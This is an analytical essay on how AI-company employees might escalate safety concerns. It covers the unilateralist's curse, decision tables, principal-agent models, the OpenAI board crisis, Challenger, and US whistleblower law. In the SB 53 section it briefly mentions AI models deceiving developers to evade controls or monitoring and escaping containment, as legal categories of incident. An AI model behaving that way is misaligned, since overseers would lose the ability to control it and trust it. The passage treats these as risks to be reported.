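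A subtler argument against acting alone applies when many people know the same secret. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has an imperfect estimate of whether the action would help. If each acts on that estimate, the person with the highest estimate decides for the whole group. In a company where any researcher could send a test result to a newspaper, the most alarmed researcher will decide for everyone.

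In their model, the action has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. If V is negative, nobody should act. Let p be the chance that one person wrongly estimates the value as positive. With N people whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose that publishing would do harm, with V = −1, and that each person's error in estimating V follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person would then wrongly choose to publish about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person publishes rises to about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten, even if nobody is selfish or unusually careless.

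Colleagues' errors are less independent than the model assumes, because they see the same data and talk to one another. If ten researchers rely on the same mistaken test, their judgments are closer to one person's than to ten independent ones. The size of the group then matters less, but the test is still mistaken.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the bias disappears. They can pool their evidence before anyone decides. They can also raise their own standard of proof by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else thought it a mistake. In one version of the model, a person should act only if her estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 when two people are able to act, or 1 when four are. Or they can defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote, while still thinking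 the majority is wrong.

Some admired whistleblowers would have stayed silent if they had followed this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Bostrom and colleagues concede that most of his peers with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may be more likely to remember the times when acting alone turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives more weight to their concession that history does not clearly support the principle.

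*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, some of them AI researchers. People usually acted alone too often, as the theory predicts. But they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more cautious when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A small team testing an unreleased model fits that description. The fear of dismissal adds to this caution, so too much silence may be the more likely mistake there.

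The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block something that needs everyone's cooperation, as Bostrom and colleagues note. If a safety report has to pass a manager, a compliance officer and an executive before it reaches the board, and each can stop it, the least worried of the three decides whether the board sees it. Competing developers face the original form of the curse. If five companies could release a dangerous capability, the one that considers it least dangerous will release it first. An employee who goes to an outside authority may therefore be acting unilaterally to correct someone else's unilateral decision.

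### Why a confidential report is safer than publication

An employee who publishes a safety concern acts on her own judgement, and nobody can undo the publication. A confidential report to a body that checks what it receives starts an inquiry instead. The most alarmed employee still determines whether that body learns of the problem, but someone else decides whether to act on it.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a parallel from medicine. A researcher uses a computer program to find a molecule that might treat malaria, and the program also flags possible side effects. She should almost certainly pass the molecule on for further development, because the later stages exist largely to catch such dangers. Withholding it would lose a possible drug for little gain in safety.

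In the earlier example, there was an 82% chance that at least one of the ten researchers would wrongly publish. Suppose instead that they can report only to an authority, which investigates once and rejects four out of five false alarms. The chance of a harmful result falls to about 16% (0.82 × 0.2), roughly what it would be if only one person could publish. The authority can also interview the other nine researchers and so use what the whole group knows.

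An outside authority can guard against the unilateralist's curse only if it can verify what it hears. An office without technical staff or access to the company's records can either ignore every tip or act on the most frightening ones, which brings the curse back by letting the most alarmed employee determine what happens. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no protective measures, and gives future AI as an example. Publication can't protect trade secrets or dangerous information, but Bommasani and colleagues note that a clear reporting process can help keep them out of the wrong hands.

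### An example: ten days before release

A researcher at an AI company finds that a new model gives more help with biological weapons than the company's safety framework allows without stronger safeguards. Her manager thinks the test exaggerates the danger and still plans to release the model in ten days. She has already written to the safety committee.

Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that releasing a model in breach of the company's own policy was not always unlawful. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a California authority might have grounds to act.

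The table compares her options. **All the numbers are illustrative**, including the 60% chance that she is right and the 100 units of harm from an uncorrected release. The harm from a false alarm is in the same units. The expected gain is 0.6 × the chance of correction × 100, minus 0.4 × the harm from a false alarm.

| Option | Typical days to a response | Chance of correction before release, if she is right | Cost if she is wrong | Expected gain |
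|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the internal review | 30 | 5% | 0 | 3 |
| Board | 5 | 35% | 3 | 20 |
| Regulator, in confidence | 14 | 15% | 5 | 7 |
| Independent auditor | 7 | 20% | 4 | 10 |
| Press | 2 | 45% | 40 | 11 |
| Board and regulator together | 5 to 14 | 45% | 8 | 24 |

Waiting does no harm if the employee is wrong, but if she is right, the model will almost certainly be on sale before anyone answers her. The board can stop the release with one decision. A regulator has to read the report, find someone who understands it and ask the company for records, which is hard to do in the ten days before release. An auditor who already has access could repeat the test within a week but has no power to stop the release. Going to the press is fastest, but a mistake there does the most damage because she cannot take the story back. Proving her claim may also mean publishing details that an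 attacker could use.

Reporting to the board and the regulator at the same time has about the same chance of success as going to the press (1 − 0.65 × 0.85 ≈ 0.45, if the two act independently), and does a fifth as much harm if she is mistaken. With these figures, going to the press is better than going to the board alone only if she is at least 79% sure she is right, and better than reporting to both only if she is practically certain.

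The ranking changes if the board merely approves what the executives decide. If the board's chance of correcting the release falls from 35% to 10%, reporting to the board and regulator together has an expected gain of 11, the same as going to the press. If the regulator could then act quickly enough to raise its own chance from 15% to 40%, the gain would go back up to 24. So the case for going to the press depends a good deal on how slow the regulator is.

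It also matters whether the company can withdraw the model after release, because the table counts only corrections made before then. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, a regulator who needs three weeks can still have it withdrawn, so reporting in confidence is worth more than the table shows. If the company plans to publish the weights, anyone can copy them on the first day, and a late correction achieves little.

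The figures do not include what the employee herself might lose by reporting. She may not be able to tell in advance whether the law protects her report, so she should speak to a lawyer before contacting anyone else outside the company.

On these assumptions, she should give the safety committee two or three days to answer in writing. If it refuses or doesn't answer, she should go to the board and the regulator on the same day, tell both the release date, and offer the names of colleagues who can confirm or dispute the test. Read literally, De George's conditions require her to wait for the board's answer before going public. But if neither body has responded by the last day or two before the release, waiting longer serves no purpose, and there is a case for telling the public that the model exceeds the company's own threshold while withholding the test itself.

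## When a higher authority can correct the people who run a company

An employee who takes a concern to a board or a regulator is relying on that body to change what the executives do. Such bodies usually have some legal right to intervene, but the right alone may achieve little. To correct executives who have heard the argument and still want to go ahead, an authority has to meet six conditions:

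1. It hears of the problem.
2. It can verify what it hears.
3. It does not depend on the dominant coalition.
4. It has a remedy that hurts the company or binds it.
5. It wants to use that remedy.
6. It acts in time.

Executives sometimes yield to a body with less authority because it persuades them or they dislike the publicity, but an employee can't count on that.

### Why each condition matters

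Many concerns never reach anyone with power over the executives. In Management Issues' *Understanding whistle-blowers*, Janet Near says that 80 per cent of whistleblowers who first report a problem internally go no further. Some stop because managers fix the problem, so the figure does not measure how many unresolved dangers never reach a higher authority. Still, a regulator that waits for reports will learn of only a fraction of employees' concerns.

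An authority that receives a report must then find out whether it is true. The executives will have an answer ready, and an official who cannot tell which account is right has good reason to accept the executives' version, because stopping a safe product is an expensive mistake.

The case for independence rests on the sociologist Richard Emerson's theory, which Near and Miceli adopt, that power is the inverse of dependence. An employer has power over an engineer who can't find another job, and an engineer who is hard to replace has some power over the employer. Similarly, a board that cannot run the company without its chief executive has a lot to lose by dismissing him, and a government that relies on the company's models for its own work also risks a lot by acting against the company's leaders.

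A remedy can penalize the company, as a large fine does, or legally bind it, as a court order does. Officials with both evidence and a remedy may still not act because they share the company's aims, fear losing in court or hope to work in the industry later. A correction may also come too late to help, as it would after a model's weights become public.

### When the company depends on the practice

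Near and Miceli predict that organisations are more likely to refuse to stop a wrongful practice, and to punish the person who reported it, when they depend heavily on the practice. Dependence is greater when the organisation badly needs what the practice brings in and has no other way to get it. Their example is a multinational that must bribe local officials to keep its sales offices in a country open. If it can find no legal substitute, it will resist change.

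An AI developer can probably add a filter to a product without much trouble. A report that calls for delaying the company's main model while a competitor releases one will meet more resistance, even if the evidence is equally good.

An authority can give a company a reason to stop a harmful practice by making it more expensive to continue. Near and Miceli describe a company that learns from an employee that one of its products may injure people. The company may halt production because it expects lawsuits if the employee tells outsiders. The internal report succeeds in this case partly because outsiders could punish the company for ignoring it.

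But the penalty has to be large enough. Suppose delaying a release would cost a developer $200 million, and the developer sees a 25% chance of a fine if it releases on schedule. If it cares only about money, it will do so unless the fine exceeds $800 million (200 ÷ 0.25). An order that forbids the release can work however much the developer would gain, provided a court will enforce it.

The evidence for this prediction is less developed than the theory. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Near and Miceli called research on what makes whistleblowers effective "woefully absent" and offered propositions for others to test. *What Difference Can One Person Make?* (2005) found in survey data that an organisation's dependence on the whistleblower and on the wrongdoing both predicted effectiveness, while the whistleblowers' demographic characteristics did not. That fits the view that the balance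 of power matters more than who the whistleblower is.

An organisation's dependence on wrongdoing also affects which cases outsiders see. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Employees were more likely to report outside when the organisation seemed to depend on the wrongdoing and threatened retaliation. Regulators should therefore expect to see a disproportionate share of the cases in which a company is hardest to correct.

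Internal pressure may also be least useful in these cases. Miceli, Near and Dworkin note in *A Word to the Wise* (2009) that members of an organisation can come to see an entrenched practice as normal and legitimate, but that outside forces such as regulators and the market can still persuade top managers to stop it.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over the board, which top executives may dominate, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what their own divisions propose. They explain the gap between formal and real authority mainly by who has the information.

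Their model has a superior and a subordinate, such as a board and its executives. The company can carry out one of several projects or none. At first, neither side knows what any project is worth, and each side would lose so much from at least one of them that it won't choose blindly. The board learns the value of every project with probability E, and the executives with probability e. Each side can raise its own probability by making more effort, but finds effort burdensome.

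If the board knows the values, it picks the project it likes best, whatever the executives propose. If only the executives know them, they propose their own favourite and the board approves it, because it expects to gain something from that project and might do worse by choosing for itself. If neither side knows, nothing goes ahead. The executives' choice therefore prevails with probability

(1 − E)e.

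Suppose that e is 0.9 and a whistleblower's report raises E from 0.1 to 0.6. The chance that the executives get their way then falls from 0.81 to 0.36. The report makes the board's existing rights more effective without giving it new ones.

The executives may respond to closer scrutiny, so the full model also works out how hard each side tries. The board's favourite project is worth B to the board, and the executives' favourite is worth b to them. When the other side gets its way, the board expects αB and the executives βb. The numbers α and β, which are above 0 and at most 1, measure how closely the two sides' interests agree. Writing g and h for the costs of effort, the expected payoffs are:

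Board: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Executives: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − h(e)

Each side increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

(1 − E)b = h′(e)

The board investigates more when it has more at stake and when its interests differ more from the executives'. The executives put in less effort when the board investigates more, because the board is more likely to overrule them.

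How much less effort the executives make depends on how burdensome it is. Suppose the burden rises with the square of e, scaled so that the executives choose e = 0.9 when E is 0.1. They will then choose e = 1 − E.

| | Board decides | Executives' choice prevails | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report (E = 0.1, e = 0.9) | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| After an unexpected report (E = 0.6, e = 0.9) | 60% | 36% | 4% |
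| Executives expect such reports (E = 0.6, e = 0.4) | 60% | 16% | 24% |

A single surprise report leaves e at 0.9 because the executives have already done their work. If they come to expect such reports, their choice prevails even less often, but they also learn less about the options. In an AI company, that could mean less research into which safeguards work.

Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or tax evasion, and closer checking simply improves behaviour. A regulator therefore has little reason to worry about discouraging initiative when it checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but more reason when it wants to choose between lawful designs.

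The model also helps explain why an authority cannot rely on executives to volunteer information. The executives expect βb if the board knows the values and eb if it does not, so they help the board investigate only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.9, they will help only if the board's favourite project is worth more than 90% as much to them as their own. Well-informed executives whose aims differ from the board's will keep quiet, but an employee's report can supply the information they withhold.

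Subordinates also gain real authority when their superior oversees many others, because the superior has less time to investigate each one. Having several superiors can have a similar effect, because each gets only part of the benefit of investigating and may leave the work to the others. An AI company that answers to a board, a state attorney general and several federal agencies may not be examined very closely by any of them.

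In one version of the model, the superior investigates a project only after a subordinate proposes it, and the project earns no revenue during the investigation. The sooner competitors will make the product obsolete, the less time the superior spends investigating, and the superior may not investigate at all. Subordinates might therefore delay proposing a project the superior would dislike, although a late proposal can itself arouse suspicion.

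If one of the possible projects would do real damage, an uninformed superior can still exert control by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate provides checkable evidence that rules that project out. A regulator could do this if a company needs its approval before release, but one that can act only after release has lost much of that leverage.

### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, the board can overrule the executives without any downside, and the executives stay. Aghion and Tirole left out resignation because the board's decision never makes the executives worse off than doing nothing. They note that resignation would be a natural addition to the model if the decision could cause the executives a substantial loss.

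If a superior lets a project start and stopping it later has drawbacks, the superior intervenes only when the benefits of stopping outweigh them. A subordinate with a moderately bad project therefore gets away with it. Any authority that can act only after an AI model is on the market is in the same position as this superior.

Each side in the model learns either everything or nothing, so nobody acts on a false alarm. The increase in E from 0.1 to 0.6 therefore depends on the assumption that the authority can tell whether the report is true.

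The model also includes only the gains to the superior and the subordinate. A fully informed board will still approve a dangerous release if the board profits and other people bear the risk. Giving an authority more information protects the public only to the extent that the authority wants what the public wants.

### Collusion between supervisor and supervised

An earlier paper by Jean Tirole, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), deals with supervisors who would rather not report what they find. In its model, an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. Output depends on the worker's effort and on how productive the conditions are, neither of which the owner can see. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions, and can hide it but cannot forge it.

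When conditions are good, a worker can take it easy and let the owner think that conditions were bad. Proof of good conditions would end this, so the worker can offer the supervisor part of the gain from hiding it. The owner's main defence is to pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to suppress it. The owner can also reduce what the worker gains from concealment, which leaves less to offer as a bribe. Under the best contract, no one pays a bribe, but preventing bribes costs the owner money.

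The cost depends on the supervisor and the evidence. *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion* (Faure-Grimaud et al., 2005) finds that it rises steadily with the supervisor's aversion to risk, though the owner always prefers to pay it. One reason is that a reward for finding proof makes the supervisor's income uncertain. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) studies a supervisor who monitors a worker's effort, and finds that possible collusion costs the owner nothing extra if the report is "hard" information, meaning evidence that others can check. Safety test records are closer to hard information than an expert's opinion that a model is safe enough, so it is harder for an official and a company to agree to misreport them.

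For AI, the owner is the public, the supervisor is a regulator or an auditor and the worker is the developer. A bribe need not be cash. It could be the prospect of a well-paid job, or further contracts for an auditor whom the developer pays. In simplified form, the supervisor reports honestly if

w + qF ≥ kR,

where w is the reward for reporting, q the chance that concealment comes to light, F the penalty for it, R the developer's gain from concealment and k the share of that gain that can reach the supervisor.

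Suppose that R is 100, k is 0.3, F is 60 and there is no reward. If q is 0.1, the supervisor expects to gain 30 and lose 6 by concealing the evidence, and so conceals it. If employees can report to someone else and q rises to 0.6, the expected penalty rises to 36, which exceeds the gain, so the supervisor does better by disclosing the evidence. Whistleblowers thus help keep regulators honest as well as companies, but only if they can report to someone other than the official who is hiding the evidence. A ban on supervisors taking jobs in the industry lowers k instead.

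Collusion in this sense requires an exchange, but an official may be just as unwilling to act without one if they sincerely believe that strict rules would give another country the lead in AI. Neither rewards nor penalties for concealment address that kind of unwillingness.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had the right to do so. A nonprofit then controlled the business, and investors had no vote on who ran it. Within five days, the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

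In between, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered Altman and Brockman jobs and made clear that their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman.

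The board had heard complaints about Altman, held the strongest remedy a board has and used it without delay. But it did not meet the condition of independence, because it could not run OpenAI without the staff and Microsoft, and they sided with Altman. In the basic model of formal and real authority, an informed board with the right to decide always gets its way, so the model would not have predicted this result. The threat of mass resignation made overruling Altman far more damaging than the board had expected. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

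Others put more of the blame on how the directors acted. The board gave staff almost no evidence and had not secured the support of Microsoft or of Mira Murati, the interim chief executive it appointed, who soon backed Altman's return. On this view, a board with a documented case could have kept enough of the company on its side. The accusations may also have been poorly verified. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, but testified that he had relied partly on second-hand accounts.

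A third view is that the directors were wrong and the employees, who knew Altman better, corrected them. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board had also had trouble finding out about problems.

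The employees' letter is weak evidence that Altman was in the right. Many who signed it were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his departure threatened the sale. Better evidence against Altman might have divided the staff, but even a board with a perfect case would have faced employees who could leave together and take most of the company's value with them.

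The board made this worse by dismissing a popular chief executive, which gave nearly everyone at OpenAI a reason to fight. An order to postpone one release might not have. The board did not lose completely, since Altman returned without his board seat and regained it only after the WilmerHale review. An outside regulator would be stronger in one respect, because it does not need a company's employees to keep its own office running.

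### The Challenger launch decision

The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch were worried about the rubber seals, called O-rings, in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Cold made the rubber less flexible, and the forecast for the morning of 28 January 1986 was below freezing. NASA managers attacked the engineers' recommendation not to launch in a conference call the evening before, and Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. A senior executive told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement.

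The call ended at about 11.15 p.m., and the shuttle took off a little over twelve hours later. The engineers had no outside authority that could have heard them, examined the data and stopped the launch in so little time.

The presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know of Thiokol's original recommendation or of the engineers' continuing opposition. These officials had the formal authority to postpone the launch, but mid-level managers controlled what they heard. Thiokol was in a poor position to insist, because NASA was its customer and the two were negotiating over future booster contracts.

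Time was short on the night of the call, but Roger Boisjoly had warned in an internal memo in July 1985 that a failure of the seals could cost lives. An outside body with technical staff would have had six months to investigate. It would also have found useful evidence. The commission later pointed out that the seals had been damaged on all four earlier flights where their temperature was 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below, but on only three of twenty warmer flights. The engineers did not present the full comparison during the call, which made their case look weaker than it was.

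Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the Challenger launch, told the commission investigating the disaster that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas earlier reviews had required them to show that it was safe. Under the usual rule, the launch would have been postponed if the argument was still unsettled at midnight, and no one would have needed to find an outside authority.

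## What United States law protects

In the United States, an employee's legal protection from punishment for reporting a danger to an outside authority depends on the state she works in, her job, whether her employer's shares trade publicly and whether the danger involves breaking a law. California has a statute written for safety staff at AI developers. Federal law mainly protects employees who report fraud, though a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is pending in Congress.

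### Who can use SB 53

SB 53's whistleblower provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*. They apply to "frontier developers". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff of AI companies, explains that a company becomes one when it starts training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

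Working for such a company is not enough. According to the definitions on FindLaw, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
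- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A tester who checks whether a model can escape its environment clearly qualifies, but an engineer who works on something else and comes across a worrying result by chance probably doesn't. Contractors don't qualify either, although LawAI describes an early draft that would have protected them.

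### What the report has to show

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe her information shows either that the company has violated SB 53's own safety rules or that a catastrophic risk from the company's activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", even if it has broken no law. Her belief may turn out to be wrong, as long as it was reasonable given what she knew.

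The definition of catastrophic risk is strict. There has to be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
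- It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 also excludes some risks altogether, such as those from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice kills 300 people over a year. That is six times the threshold, but no single incident caused the deaths, and bad advice is not on the list. An employee who warned of it could not rely on the catastrophic-risk clause. The statute sets no minimum probability, so a tester who sees a 2% chance of a mass-casualty attack could argue that the risk is material because so many people might die, but she can't be sure that a court would agree.

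### Where the employee can take it

Under the whistleblower section (full text also on FindLaw), employees can report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

The list of permitted recipients leaves out journalists, independent researchers and California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency to which developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. An employee who tells that office about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law may therefore not be protected. Inside the company, a compliance lawyer whose job has nothing to do with AI risk may not count as a permitted recipient either.

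Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, covering the investigation and what the company has done in response. They must also share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

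If a report accuses an officer or director, SB 53 does not require the company to share it with that person. But the relevant section neither forbids the company from sharing it nor requires an independent investigator, so SB 53 only partly solves the problem of reports reaching the executive whose decision they criticise.

Anyone with a good-faith belief, meaning an honest one, can use the anonymous internal process, but SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for the belief. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry can therefore use the process, but SB 53 may not protect her if the company works out who she is.

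### If the company retaliates

Suppose a tester loses her job a month after writing to the Attorney General, and the company says she missed deadlines. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is higher than the usual one in civil cases, and the company, which has to meet it, also holds most of the records.

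An employee who sues over retaliation can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, for example to keep her in her job. She only needs to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider how the retaliation might frighten her colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

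The California section sets no minimum payment and no multiple of lost wages, though an employee can combine its remedies with those in other California laws. It also doesn't stop a company from sending the dispute to private arbitration if the employee's contract requires that. Federal arbitration law generally overrides state bans on such clauses, so an effective ban has to come from Congress.

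### California's general statute

SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 of the Labor Code in place, and for many employees the older statute is more useful. It protects every employee in California, whatever their job, who reports lawbreaking to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 also created new violations for employees to report. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and Kodama and Chen point out that a breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million. A marketing manager who learns that the company skipped a test required by its framework, or made false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, can now report a violation of state law.

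This protection is only as broad as the company's promises. Employees can easily tell whether a developer ran a particular test that its framework requires before every release, but they may have nothing definite to report if the framework only requires testing "as appropriate". A developer can therefore reduce its staff's protection, perhaps unintentionally, by writing a vaguer framework.

### New York and Illinois

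New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or that its activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The statute sets no minimum number of casualties. Before going to a public body, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor. There are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

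The RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as quite similar, except that RAISE requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report incidents. The final version of RAISE has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York will have to rely on section 740, which will then also cover reports of RAISE violations by developers.

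*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that most state laws other than New York's protect only reports of legal violations. Illinois is also an exception and, according to LawAI, protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. An AI engineer in New York or Chicago can therefore have better protection for some warnings than one in San Francisco, where many of the leading developers are based.

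### Why most federal law misses AI safety warnings

Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one industry or subject at a time. LawAI cites protections for railway workers who report safety violations and for employees of food companies. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to employers in general, but it deals with hazards to workers. No equivalent statute protects an engineer who thinks a model endangers the public.

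The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but only those made by government employees. Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the Hugging Face attack and find it unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had spotted the danger beforehand and told a government body.

Retaliation can also be a crime. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that anyone who retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence faces up to ten years in prison. This applies at private companies too, but only when the information concerns a federal offence, and it does not cover reports to Congress.

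Where no statute applies, a fired employee may still be able to sue under judge-made law, which typically forbids dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, and public safety can qualify as one. But the rules vary by state, and LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether they will protect a particular report.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Two federal laws passed after financial scandals can protect AI staff who report a safety problem that also involves fraud. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who reasonably believe they are reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule or another federal law on fraud against shareholders. They can report to a supervisor, a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, or Congress.

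The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money than Sarbanes-Oxley but covers fewer reports. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee fired after telling only her manager has no claim under Dodd-Frank, though she may have one under Sarbanes-Oxley. Dodd-Frank can also cover employees of private companies, because securities law forbids fraud when those companies sell shares. The SEC also pays rewards for some tips.

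The table compares both laws with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, known as S.1792 in the Senate.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | S.1792 (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the report is about | Fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule | A breach of securities law | A breach of federal law involving AI, a danger the company has not properly addressed, or weak security against theft of advanced AI |
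| Who must receive it | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC | A supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress |
| Where a claim starts | Labor Department | Federal court | Labor Department |
| Lost pay | Back pay with interest | Double back pay with interest | Double back pay with interest |
| Forced arbitration | Banned | Several courts have allowed it | Banned |

Courts and officials have sometimes read Sarbanes-Oxley narrowly. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

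### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic came under section 806 when it registered its shares for public trading, which began on 19 November 2026. Its employees now have federal protection if they tell a manager that the company is deceiving investors, even if they haven't gone to the SEC. Their contracts also can't force them to take a Sarbanes-Oxley claim to arbitration. The board's audit committee must maintain a confidential, anonymous channel for complaints about accounting, but the law doesn't require one for complaints about model safety. Staff at Google and Meta already had these protections because their companies were publicly traded.

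A company that goes public also makes more statements that could turn out to be false, because it has to publish regular reports for investors. An AI developer's reports are likely to discuss safety. Suppose one of them states that the company tests every model against its safety framework, and a researcher knows that it released an important model without this testing. If she reasonably believes that the statement misled investors about something that mattered to them, Sarbanes-Oxley protects her when she reports it.

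SEC rules also require listed companies to have procedures for getting important information to the people who write their SEC filings. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, including one that it lacked such procedures for complaints of workplace misconduct. If a safety team's findings never reach the people who draft Anthropic's filings, the team might be able to make a similar complaint to the SEC.

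Securities law protects investors from deception, and a company can be honest about a dangerous product. If a filing warns that models may escape control and cause serious harm, an employee will struggle to argue that the company hid that risk. She has a stronger case if the filing describes an escape as merely possible when one has already happened. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that this kind of statement can mislead investors.

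The listing may also make it easier to value what an employee loses. Courts have treated lost equity as speculative in some employment cases, according to Gitau and colleagues. Publicly traded shares have a known price, although a court could still treat unvested shares as speculative.

### What S.1792 would add

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with bipartisan support. Its main innovation is to protect reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. An "AI violation" would include any breach of federal law involving AI, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill separately covers security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

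Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees would need only to act in good faith. The standard in the bill's wording is slightly stricter, because the employee must reasonably believe that there is a violation. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required the threat of a catastrophe to find a danger substantial and specific. That standard is therefore much easier to meet than SB 53's catastrophic-risk test.

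The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide the case within 180 days, the employee could take it to federal court for a jury trial. Remedies would include getting the job back, double back pay, compensation and legal costs. Employees could not sign these rights away, and a contract could not require them to go through arbitration before seeking relief.

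The bill allows up to six years to bring a court case, but the employee has to complain to the Labor Department first. The bill takes the procedure for those complaints from an aviation whistleblower law, which gives employees 90 days to file. An employee who waited a year to see a lawyer could miss the earlier deadline.

S.1792 also does not create an office or hotline to receive reports, although LawAI recommends that any federal bill do so. Without one, employees would have to work out themselves which agency understands AI and has the power to act.

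### Where the federal proposals stand

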